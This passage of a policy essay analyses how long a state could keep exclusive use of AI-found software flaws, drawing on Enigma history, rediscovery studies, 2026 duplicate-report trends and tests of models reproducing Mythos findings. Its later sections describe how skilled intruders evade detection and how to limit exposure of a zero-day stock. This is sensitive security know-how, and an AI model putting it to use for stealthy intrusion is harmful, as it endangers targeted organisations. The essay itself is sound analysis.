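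Fastjson, another case from July 2026, involved no patch. It is a code library from the Chinese company Alibaba that Java programs use to read JSON, a common data format. A flaw in its older 1.x versions let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *A JSON RCE bug is about to rock the Java world* that attacks began a day after the security firm FearsOff published details of the flaw. PentesterLab adds that the researchers had mentioned the flaw earlier, which was enough for other people to start looking and build working exploits before the full details came out.

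Open-source maintainers have long tried to disguise security patches, for instance by mixing the fix with thousands of lines of unrelated tidying. Nyffenegger, who wrote the PentesterLab essay, doubts that this still works, because a language model can easily read the extra lines. He suggests that maintainers might instead mislead readers about the reason for a change, perhaps by presenting a security fix as an optimisation. He does not know whether open-source projects could do this without giving up the transparency they depend on.

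Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, has stopped relying on a delay between patch and attack. It used to give users 30 days to install a patch before publishing the technical details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that the team was dropping this period. She described assuming no delay between patch and exploitation as a reasonable, though imperfect, model of how attackers behave.

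### Backlogs and machines that nobody updates

Maintainers have thousands of reports they haven't dealt with, and some users never install the patches that do appear. One could argue that a state can therefore rely on software flaws for years, much as Britain relied on breaking Enigma. This is most plausible for the software described in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. Many internet-connected devices have no security team to update them, and some cannot accept a patch. Industrial equipment in power grids and refineries tends to run old software. Schneier also doubts that AI will become as good at patching flaws as at finding them, since a patch requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole system.

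The argument works for access to computers, but a lead also requires that others do not know how to get in. Once a researcher has reported a flaw, it usually stays secret for only a limited time, even if the maintainer has not patched it. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it. Silvanovich announced that the limit would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with those the company reports on or after 1 January 2027.

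Anthropic has not always met its own deadlines for making flaws public. In November it had still not made public some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It will also agree on longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard. A state that already knew of such a flaw could keep using it for longer, although the maker and Anthropic would also know about it.

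Much of the backlog would be of little use to a spy. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. The true number could be higher, because other attacks may have gone unnoticed and most of Anthropic's findings are not yet public. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from an Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones.

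A secret flaw lasts a long time on machines that nobody updates, but it often gives a state little advantage there. If a server has had no updates since 2022, a criminal who reads public advisories can break in using flaws published since then. Secret flaws are most useful against organisations that install patches promptly, but those organisations will also remove the flaw soonest once the software's maker finds it.

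The main exception is a careful organisation that depends on a neglected component. Alibaba released the last 1.x version of Fastjson in May 2022, and Cimpanu expected the old library to be present in almost every bank and government network. Someone who knew of its flaw then could have used it for four years, even against organisations that installed every available update. If no rival had found the flaw, that person would have had a hidden lead against every vulnerable system until FearsOff revealed it. Alibaba had not released a patch for version 1, so users then had to turn on the restricted SafeMode setting or move to version 2 to protect themselves. Attackers could still get into the systems of anyone who did neither, but they no longer needed secret knowledge to do so.

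## Estimate whether rivals will find the same flaws

A state may have no lead even if the software's maker never repairs the flaw it found, because a rival may have found the same flaw. The best-dated examples of such rediscovery come from secret cryptography. Governments and companies acknowledged some discoveries years later, so researchers can compare their dates with those of the published research.

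### Secret cryptology that outsiders reinvented

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal paper that they could do without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a practical method in 1973. The recipient hands out the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can use that product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

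GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but outsiders had caught up two decades earlier without a leak. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and the key exchange in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method very close to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by about six years on the general idea, four on the encryption method and two on the key exchange.

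Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences appear in the output more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM researchers knew of the technique by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard, and they built the cipher to resist it. The NSA already knew of it, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM learned of it, and were surprised by how well the standard withstood it. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 why the standard was so resistant.

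Ellis, Cocks and the IBM team discovered methods, so their work resembles an AI model that finds flaws more than it resembles any single flaw. The gaps of two to 16 years are only a rough guide to how long such a model would stay exclusive. Very few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas many companies now compete to build better models. But the known cases leave out any secret methods that outsiders still haven't found, and the gaps for those methods would be longer.

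### Two studies from before AI

In 2017 two groups tried to measure how often people rediscover software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used records from a private group that develops exploits, many of which governments use. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching databases, mailing lists and blogs for any sign that someone else had made it public.

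By March 2016, outsiders had found and disclosed about 40 percent of the flaws. Ablon and Bogart also calculated that if the group had thrown out its dead exploits once a year, it would have lost 5.7 percent of its stock in the median year.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at flaws that people had reported to the software's makers. Of 2,679 such flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two independent finders. The rate was 21.9 percent for Google's Android, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 10.8 percent for Chrome. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it was 3.5 percent, or two flaws out of 57. Second reports tended to arrive quickly. Among the Android flaws, 13.9 percent had one within a month and 20.2 percent within three months.

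The studies counted different things, which accounts for much of the gap between them. Many people who report flaws want the rewards that software makers offer, so they search the same popular products. The group in the RAND study wanted flaws good enough for its customers to use, and those may be harder to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation. The most severe flaws in its data had duplicate reports 16.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 percent for the next two severity levels.

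Herr and colleagues could also count duplicates only for a short time. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the records miss anyone who would have found it a year later. A person connected with OpenSSL told them its patches could appear within seven days. Makers also fail to record some duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. So the true rates for these products were probably higher. They would not necessarily apply to the flaws a spy agency holds, because the sample includes only flaws that somebody found and reported, which are likely to be easier to find than most.

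The RAND study's more serious limitation is that it could compare the group's exploits only with flaws that had become public. If Russian or Chinese intelligence had found one of the same flaws and kept it secret, the records would look as if nobody had found it. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries to estimate rivals' secret ones, which they call a weak assumption. Rival agencies' discoveries might overlap more than the public rate, because the agencies look for similar flaws with similar techniques, or less, because an agency with a few good ways into a product often stops looking for more. The group that supplied the data also had a commercial interest in the answer, since a low rate of rediscovery makes secret exploits look like a better purchase.

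The NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked are one small sample of a real agency's stock. Herr and colleagues counted five serious flaws in them. Someone else had already been using one of the five, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but nobody outside the NSA knows whether those five were typical.

### How long a stock would last

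If a state loses the same share *r* of its remaining flaws each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Loss each year | Time until half is gone | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 11.8 years | 75% |
| 13.5% | 4.8 years | 48% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 50% | 1 year | 3% |

Ablon and Bogart followed individual exploits from the day the group found them, and the exploits had a much shorter life than a loss of 5.7 percent a year would imply. At that rate, a stock of software flaws would last longer than Britain's wartime access to Enigma. Of the 127 exploits with usable dates, 21 percent were lost in the first year, and the median survival time was 5.07 years. The constant rate they fitted to the data works out at a loss of 13.5 percent a year and an average life of 6.9 years.

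The 5.7 percent is lower because it describes the group's whole collection in a typical year. That collection included exploits that had already survived for years and some that the survival analysis left out. A state that has just found a flaw should expect something closer to the survival figures.

The rate matters less if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because the easy ones would disappear first and the rest would last longer. The two headline figures can't show whether this happened. A steady loss of 5.7 percent a year would remove 56 percent of a stock in 14 years, and the group lost only 40 percent, but it had found some of its exploits only a year or two before the study ended, so those had less time to be lost.

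In the survival data, 21 percent of the exploits disappeared in the first year, followed by roughly 10 percent of the remainder each year for the next several years. This slowdown is weak evidence that some flaws are easier to find than others, since the sample was too small to rule out a constant rate.

A holder would benefit greatly from knowing in advance which flaws are hard to find. Ablon and Bogart compared different types of flaw, operating systems and methods of attack, and found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long life. Even access to the source code made little difference, as exploits for open-source programs had an expected life of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for closed-source programs.

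AI gives a leader a test that the group did not have. The leader can run older or openly available models on the same code, report the flaws those models find, and keep only the ones they miss. The flaws it keeps would probably last longer than a random selection, but only until rivals' models improved.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

Early in 2026, developers of the Linux kernel noticed a sudden rise in duplicate reports, in which two people report the same security flaw. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said that duplicates were arriving every day, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison 2026). He also said that the security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by the spring of 2026, and that most of the new reports were correct.

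Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, also reported that different groups were finding the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Jacob Bachmeyer, a participant in the same mailing-list discussion, argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer.

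In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes the kernel's new documentation, according to which several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day. The project now requires people to report AI-found flaws in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

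The growing number of reports would have caused some of this rise even if AI had not made people's findings more alike. Three reports a week form three possible pairs, but 50 form 1,225. If each pair had the same small chance of describing one flaw, duplicates would go from rare to routine. None of the kernel developers gave a duplicate rate that could be compared with the 2017 figures.

If a flaw has been in the code for years and two people report it on the same day, they were probably responding to the same event, such as the release of a better model. Heartbleed followed a similar pattern before AI. It had been in OpenSSL for more than two years when two teams found it within days of each other. A secret flaw may therefore be fairly safe from discovery for a long time, then suddenly be at high risk when everyone gets a new tool at once.

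The discovery of one flaw can also lead people to similar ones, so a state can lose the use of a flaw that nobody was looking for in particular. Twenty-four of the exploits in the RAND study used flaws very similar to ones that had become public. By 2016 patches had disabled 13 of these exploits, but nine still worked. Ablon and Bogart also report that after the Stuxnet attack turned out to use a flaw in the handling of fonts, so many researchers began searching font code that they nearly wiped out that class of flaw.

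AI has made it much easier to find flaws similar to a known one. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes an "army" of researchers who use AI to look for similar mistakes whenever curl announces a fix. All of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in recent months involved AI in some way. Stenberg thought someone else would probably have found the flaws that Anthropic's scanning service reported to curl in November, though none of them was more than minor.

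Browser makers have seen the same rush of reports. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* says that by March 2026 the company had received more reports about Chrome than in the whole of 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), Google then changed its reward programme to encourage outsiders to look for flaws that its own tools are less likely to find. That suggests outsiders and Google's tools were finding many of the same flaws, although Google did not say how many.

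A flaw stays secret only if all of these searchers miss it, not just a rival government. Suppose 100 groups search a program independently, and each has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw during the year. The chance that at least one finds it is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Groups that use the same model are not independent, so the real figure could be lower. It could also be much higher if the shared model is good at finding that kind of flaw.

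### Whether a rival needs the best model

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, several companies tested whether weaker models could find the same flaws. They used the examples Anthropic had made public, including the flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, both of which anyone could pay to use. Each model had three attempts at each case. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and so too a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that could make a program trust a forged certificate. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

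In the wolfSSL case, the models came close to finding the flaw. One attempt noticed that the code did not check the length of a hash, a short fingerprint of a message. The real mistake, nearby, was that the program never checked whether that type of hash was acceptable for the key. The model had found the right place and a missing check, but had misunderstood why the code was dangerous.

The security company AISLE went further and tested small models that cost little to run. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* reports that all eight models AISLE tried detected the FreeBSD flaw. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code and shown it to the models. FreeBSD has millions of lines of code, and a searcher who doesn't already know about the flaw wouldn't know which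 ones to show them.

Another test shows how much that help matters. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment by Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools. Semgrep told several models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which file to search, but did not isolate the faulty lines. None found the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw.

Vidoc also started with the right file and got the opposite result, probably because of how it organised the search. It asked the model to divide the file into sections, 42 in the FreeBSD case, and then had a separate copy examine each one. A rival could do the same to an entire operating system. Vidoc spent less than $30 on each file, so searching 10,000 files would cost less than $300,000. The rival would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, which Vidoc considers the hard part.

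All of these tests were run with hindsight, so they probably overstate how well the weaker models would do in a real search. In Firefox, without hindsight, Mythos found about twelve times as many flaws as an earlier Anthropic model had. A rival with only the earlier model would presumably have missed most of them.

Mythos's lead over other models was larger in building exploits than in finding flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos on its own code and tried other leading models with the same set-up. The other models found "a fair number" of the same flaws, but usually stopped before combining them into a working attack. Vidoc did not try to build exploits.

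A rival can end a lead without matching the leader's skill at writing exploits. Anyone who recognises a flaw can report it to the maker, who will patch it. The leader's greater skill therefore keeps rivals from gaining the same access, but it does not stop the maker from repairing the flaw.

Rivals also soon catch up with the best models. Open-source models and Chinese developers were each estimated to be about a year or less behind the leading systems. Three months after the Mythos announcement, a single researcher used an OpenAI model to find the serious WordPress flaws. If the gap stays near a year, those rivals would need about that long before they could find a flaw that only the leader's current model can find. The flaw might stay hidden from them longer if nobody happens to search that program, or if the leader's model found it by luck.

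### Similar models and a large pool of flaws

We might expect two people with the same model to find the same flaws. The RAND study offers a little evidence that similar searchers converge. Five of the group's exploits turned out to duplicate others in its own collection. Two analysts had repeated their own work: one had found the same flaw three times without realising it, and the other had found a flaw in the 32-bit version of a program in 2005 and again in the 64-bit version three years later.

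An AI model's results vary more from one attempt to the next than this might suggest. Only one of Anthropic's thousand or so searches of OpenBSD is known to have found the 27-year-old flaw. If each search had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, a rival with the same model would have a 63 percent chance after 1,000 searches and a 95 percent chance after 3,000. At Anthropic's prices, those searches would cost about $20,000 and $60,000. The true chance per search is unknown, but two rich organisations that search thoroughly with the same model should find mostly the same flaws.

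It is reasonable to think that rivals with different models will find far fewer of the same flaws. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether software contains so many flaws that removing one makes little difference. The flaws found in 2026 suggest that it contained a great many. AISLE found one in curl that first appeared in a March 2001 release. One of the Firefox flaws was 15 years old. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* describes another that had survived extensive fuzzing both inside and outside Mozilla. In fuzzing, a program feeds software random or distorted input to see whether it breaks.

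Small models can also find things that larger ones miss. *Beyond Fable*, by the German security company SRLabs, describes tests of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on a laptop. With the right supporting software, it found about as many problems in two applications as much larger models did, and some of them were new. If the pool of flaws is large enough, a rival using a different model may build its own stock while finding few of the leader's.

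However, the survival of old flaws shows mainly that people and fuzzers missed them, not that two capable AI models would miss each other's finds. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that fuzzing rarely finds flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the restricted area where the browser runs code from websites, and that AI covers this part of the browser much better. These flaws were hard for everyone to find until capable models arrived, and then became easier to find for everyone with such a model.

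The overlap depends on how many flaws there are and how much they vary in how easy they are to find. Suppose a set of programs contains 10,000 flaws, and the leader and a rival each find 1,000. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the rival will have found about 10 percent of the leader's. Now suppose that 1,000 of the flaws are easy to find, and that each side finds 500 of those and 500 of the other 9,000. The rival will have found half of the leader's easy flaws but only one in 18 of its hard ones, or about 28 percent altogether, nearly triple the overlap in the first case.

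No one has yet measured rediscovery with AI well enough to replace the 2017 figures. A yearly loss of 50 percent or more seems plausible for flaws that publicly available models can find in popular open-source programs, given that kernel developers see duplicates within days. Flaws that only the leading model can find may last about as long as that model's lead. The older rate of 13.5 percent may still be reasonable for specialised equipment whose software few researchers can obtain, but a leader's most valuable targets are unlikely to all belong to that group.

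### Rivals who report a flaw and rivals who keep it

The leader can usually tell when someone reports a flaw, because the maker releases a patch. If a rival finds the flaw and keeps it secret, the leader gets no such warning, and the rival can use the flaw against the leader's own side.

Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance each year of being reported and an independent 10 percent chance of being found and kept secret by a rival. After five years, there is a 41 percent chance that somebody has reported it, a 24 percent chance that nobody has reported it but the rival has it too, and a 35 percent chance that the leader still has it to itself. A study like RAND's would detect the reports but not the rival's secret discovery, so it would put the flaw's chance of survival at 59 percent.

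Rivals can keep a flaw secret for a time before reporting it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that make software and network equipment to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The government can therefore learn of a flaw before there is a patch, even when the finder only wanted it fixed.

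China showed that it took such reporting seriously with Log4Shell, a very dangerous flaw in a widely used Java component. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw in November 2021 and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the component. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it too.

The rules encourage people who find flaws in other companies' products to inform the ministry too. A Chinese AI system that finds flaws, such as 360 Digital Security Group's, could therefore give the state a steady supply of them. Chinese intelligence could then use each flaw during the six to eleven weeks before a typical organisation fixes it. An American agency that already knew of the same flaw would lose exclusive use of it at the start of that period, and might not find out until the patch came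 out.

If a leader knew which of its flaws a rival had also found, it would have good reason to report those. Ablon and Bogart point out that repairing a shared flaw protects one's own side and takes a weapon away from the rival, whereas repairing an exclusive one gives up access for much less benefit. Otherwise, the leader has to guess, and its best clue may be a sign that someone else has used the flaw, which it will get only if somebody notices the attack.

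## Ask whether the target can see the exploitation

A target can find traces of exploitation only in places it can inspect. Britain read Enigma messages without touching a German machine, but someone who exploits a software flaw has to make the target's own computer do something, and that computer may record it.

### Why interception leaves no trace

Radio signals spread in many directions, so a British listening station could pick up the same message as U-boat headquarters. The transmitter worked the same way whether or not anyone else was listening, and a German inspector could have taken an Enigma machine apart without finding anything wrong.

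Listening to a cable is riskier, because someone has to attach equipment to it. In 1942 and 1943, the Germans found evidence that someone was tapping their teleprinter lines in Paris, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret NSA history of the German inquiries into Enigma. But a tap inside a telecommunications company's building changes nothing on the computers at either end of the line, even if the listener stores the encrypted traffic to read years later.

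The victim usually learns of interception from an outside source. In 1942 British forces in North Africa captured a German radio interception company, and Meyer writes that the British army then changed all its cipher systems. The United States gave its military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after discovering that Germany had been reading his reports and using them to help Rommel.

### What the German inquiries found

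Germany had evidence of this kind from the first weeks of the war. Its investigators found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers, and captured Polish codebreakers said they had broken Enigma. Other papers showed that the Polish codebreaking bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually well.

The investigators found a real weakness. Operators enciphered the starting position of each message twice, and the repetition could sometimes reveal the key. Exploiting it would have required a special machine or a very long punch-card operation, and the investigators doubted that the Poles had managed either, but the Poles had built such machines. Germany tightened the procedure in 1940 and kept Enigma.

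Later in the war, two senior Polish officers told the Germans that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before 1939, but they could not explain how. The young mathematicians who understood the method had escaped. Some German experts attributed the Polish success to careless operators, and the inquiry concluded that there was no current threat.

Much stronger evidence arrived in August 1943. Between 3 and 11 August, Allied forces turned up at every meeting between U-boats at sea. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department, who said the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders as they went out. Meyer writes that the service considered this agent its best in Washington.

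The German navy did not settle whether the Allies were reading its ciphers. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and a tanker at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without arranging a cover story for how they had found them. The sinkings caused a crisis over the ciphers, and the navy gave each U-boat its own settings. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943. But it thought this possible only if they had obtained both the full cipher material, by capture or from a traitor, and a codeword that only an officer on the U-boat knew.

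### Why they cleared the machine

In *Search for Security*, the historian Rebecca Ratcliff studies several of the navy's surviving investigations and argues that the investigators used flawed methods and dismissed fairly obvious signs. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and location technology.

Those explanations were hard to rule out, because the Allies had good radar and could locate a U-boat from its transmissions. A sinking that radar could explain gave the investigators very little evidence about whether Enigma was secure. They needed cases that only codebreaking could explain, which the Allies tried to avoid creating.

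*How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (Ratcliff, 2003) also faults the investigators for neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines. Enigma's huge number of settings gave little protection against a codebreaker with a good crib, or guess at part of a message. In 1944 the navy assigned a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within a few months, he showed that a crib of 50 letters was enough to recover the key. The navy ordered changes to the rotors, but they came too late to matter.

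No office saw all the evidence. An army officer on bad terms with the armed forces' cipher bureau kept the captured Polish papers from it. The navy apparently never heard about the Polish success, and the cipher bureau never heard about the agent in Washington. Meyer partly blames a 1940 order from Hitler that restricted who could know what.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Germany did little about the August 1943 warning, and its wartime code makers did not accept until 1974 that the Allies had broken Enigma. Meyer gives more weight to what the Germans did than to what their officials said after the war. From 1943 the Germans behaved as if they expected the enemy to read Enigma traffic. They told some units to use Enigma for secret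 information only in exceptional cases, sent important orders by landline or courier, and divided their traffic among many more keys.

Both accounts make sense if the Germans knew they were losing secrets but were wrong about how. Their precautions against thieves and traitors made the codebreakers' work harder without stopping it. A new rotor component that would have protected Enigma much better was ready for production in February 1943, but officials delayed a decision because they still considered the machine secure. Meyer believes any one of several such changes could have ended the codebreaking. Even though interception left no trace, the codebreakers came much closer to losing their access than its long duration suggests.

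### What an intrusion can leave behind

An intruder has to worry about the same outside evidence, and also about what the target's own machines record.

The first trace is the network traffic that delivers the exploit. Firewalls and servers keep logs of incoming requests, which is how Wordfence could date the first attacks on WordPress to the minute. A security product may not detect a zero-day exploit, because nobody has described it yet. But if the log survives, investigators can search it again once the flaw is public.

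A failed exploit may crash the program it targets. Many exploits work by overwriting memory, and a small difference between the target's version of the program and the one the attacker practised on can make them fail. The owner may dismiss the crash as an ordinary fault, but many programs send crash reports to their makers, whose engineers may recognise an attack.

Intruders usually want to be able to return, so they create an account, alter a file or install an implant, a hidden program that keeps access open. Defenders look for unexpected changes to files and accounts. Many also use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors a computer's programs for suspicious behaviour and so can catch an intruder who got in through a zero-day.

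A spy also has to get the stolen information out. An implant that contacts an unfamiliar address, or a server that suddenly sends far more data than usual, may show up in records of network traffic even if the infected computer looks normal.

Skilled intruders can reduce all of this evidence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response company, describes groups that log in with stolen passwords, use the administrators' own tools, clear logs and disguise changes to files. These groups often stay on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, firewalls and remote-access servers. These devices generally do not run detection software and have little storage for records.

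Some intruders use such a device to listen, turning on its built-in traffic recording to collect passwords and other data that pass through it (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This gives them some of the advantages of interception, since they may never need to enter the computers that sent the data. But they are inside the target's equipment, so an investigator who examines the right device can find them.

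Finding an intruder does not always reveal the flaw they used. Mandiant found that BRICKSTORM, an implant that spies have placed on such devices, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they could no longer tell how the intruder had got in. A state whose implant was found this way would lose its access to that network but could keep using the same zero-day elsewhere. Much like the German navy, its victim would know there was a leak but be unable to find the cause.

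### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, shows that even a destructive intrusion can stay hidden for a long time. It could spread on USB sticks, so it could reach the plant without an internet connection. It hid its files, and parts of it were signed with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows accepted those parts as legitimate software. While it changed the speed of the centrifuges, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, so the staff had another explanation for the damage, as the German navy had with radar.

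VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a computer in Iran that kept restarting. According to the security company Symantec, the attackers had first released that version in June 2009, so it went undetected for about a year. Symantec later discovered that someone had uploaded an earlier version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, so defenders had a copy for more than two and a half years without recognising it.

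Discovery then did far more damage than German suspicion had done to Ultra. Researchers had the code, so they could work out its target and identify the flaws it used, which Microsoft patched. German investigators never had any part of the British operation to examine.

### How long exploitation goes unnoticed

The best-known measurement comes from *Before We Knew It* (2012), in which Bilge and Dumitras searched security records from 11 million computers for attacks that had used a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks began an average of 312 days before the flaw was publicly reported. eWeek gives a range of 19 days to 30 months.

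The 312 days measure how long attackers had been using a flaw, possibly against many victims, not how long an intruder stayed inside any one network. The most recent large source on the length of intrusions is Mandiant's investigations of 2025. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

| Result | Counting starts | Counting ends |
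|---|---|---|
| 312 days, average for 18 zero-days (Bilge and Dumitras) | First recorded attack using the flaw | Public report of the flaw |
| 14 days, median for all intrusions in 2025 (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion |
| 122 days, median for espionage in 2025 (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion |
| 393 days, average for BRICKSTORM (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion |

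The 14-day median is a poor guide to what a state could achieve, because it includes intrusions by criminals who want the victim to notice. In 14 percent of all cases, and 44 percent of those involving ransomware, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The figures for espionage and BRICKSTORM are more relevant, and they suggest that a skilled state can expect to spend months inside a network, sometimes more than a year. That is still much shorter than Britain's wartime access to Enigma.

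Google's threat researchers count the zero-days they know attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reported 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The researchers attributed at least ten of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware makers and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

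The number of zero-days caught in use had stayed between 60 and 100 a year for several years. In 2026 Mythos found more flaws than that in Firefox alone, so the supply of zero-days could now be far larger than the number caught. But most software flaws are of little use to an attacker, and we can't tell from the gap how many flaws states are secretly exploiting.

### The attacks that nobody detects

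These figures leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. Bilge and Dumitras pointed out that data on a zero-day attack generally becomes available only after someone discovers the attack. Every flaw in Google's 2025 count already had a patch, so the count cannot include a flaw that a state used that year if the software's maker still does not know about it.

This can make intrusions look much shorter than they are. Suppose a state breaks into 100 networks on the same day, and each intrusion has a constant 10 percent chance per year of discovery. After two years, defenders would have found about 19 of them, after an average of slightly less than a year. Once the other 81 had also been found, the average for all 100 would be about nine and a half years.

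The opposite mistake would be to assume that many intrusions must be hidden because the data cannot rule them out. Charrier and colleagues found that web browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days they counted in 2025, a much smaller share than a few years earlier. They thought that browsers had become harder to attack and that attackers had become better at hiding, but they could not say how much each had contributed. They were more confident that the 14 zero-days they found in edge devices were an undercount, because these devices are hard to monitor.

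Missing evidence can also make a discovered intrusion look shorter than it was. If the logs go back only 90 days and the intruder has altered the dates on files, the earliest surviving trace may date from long after the intruder got in. Some of the longest recorded intrusions may therefore have lasted even longer.

Some intrusions last more than a year, and the true average duration for skilled spies is probably longer than the published one. But nobody can work out from these figures how likely a careful state is to stay hidden for five years.

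### The AI-assisted attacks of 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using tools originally designed for authorised security testing, which have AI agents carry out the steps of an attack. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission. The NCSC found the tools fast, cheap and exhaustive, but noisy and therefore easy to detect.

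These cases don't show that AI-driven hacking is always easy to see. The attackers exploited weaknesses that were already well known, and many probably did not mind if the victim eventually noticed. The FBI warned that state-sponsored groups were using Artex too, so some states accept the risk of detection. But a state with a secret stock of zero-days has much more to lose if it is detected. The NCSC cautioned that future tools might be harder to detect if their makers prioritized stealth.

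Much of the noise comes from trying one possible weakness after another on the target's own systems. A state can avoid most of it by searching a copy of the software on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it ran Mythos on isolated machines. Failed attempts crash only the state's machines, and the target receives nothing until the exploit is ready. The target cannot see the search, just as Germany could not see the work at Bletchley Park. A state cannot do this with software it is unable to copy, such as a program a bank wrote for its own use.

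The wave of noisy attacks could either hide a careful intruder or lead to their discovery. Security teams dealing with thousands of crude attacks may overlook a quiet one. But an organisation that responds by keeping better logs and watching its routers may find a spy who has been there for years. David Chismon, an NCSC official who co-wrote the warning, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

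A careful state also has to decide how many targets to attack. Suppose each intrusion has a 1 percent chance of leading someone to the flaw, independently of the others. The chance of exposing the flaw would be 5 percent after five intrusions and 87 percent after 200. Bletchley Park could start reading another German network's messages without giving Germany anything more to find. AI makes it easy to break into hundreds of networks at once, but a state that wants to keep its flaws secret may have to leave most of them alone.

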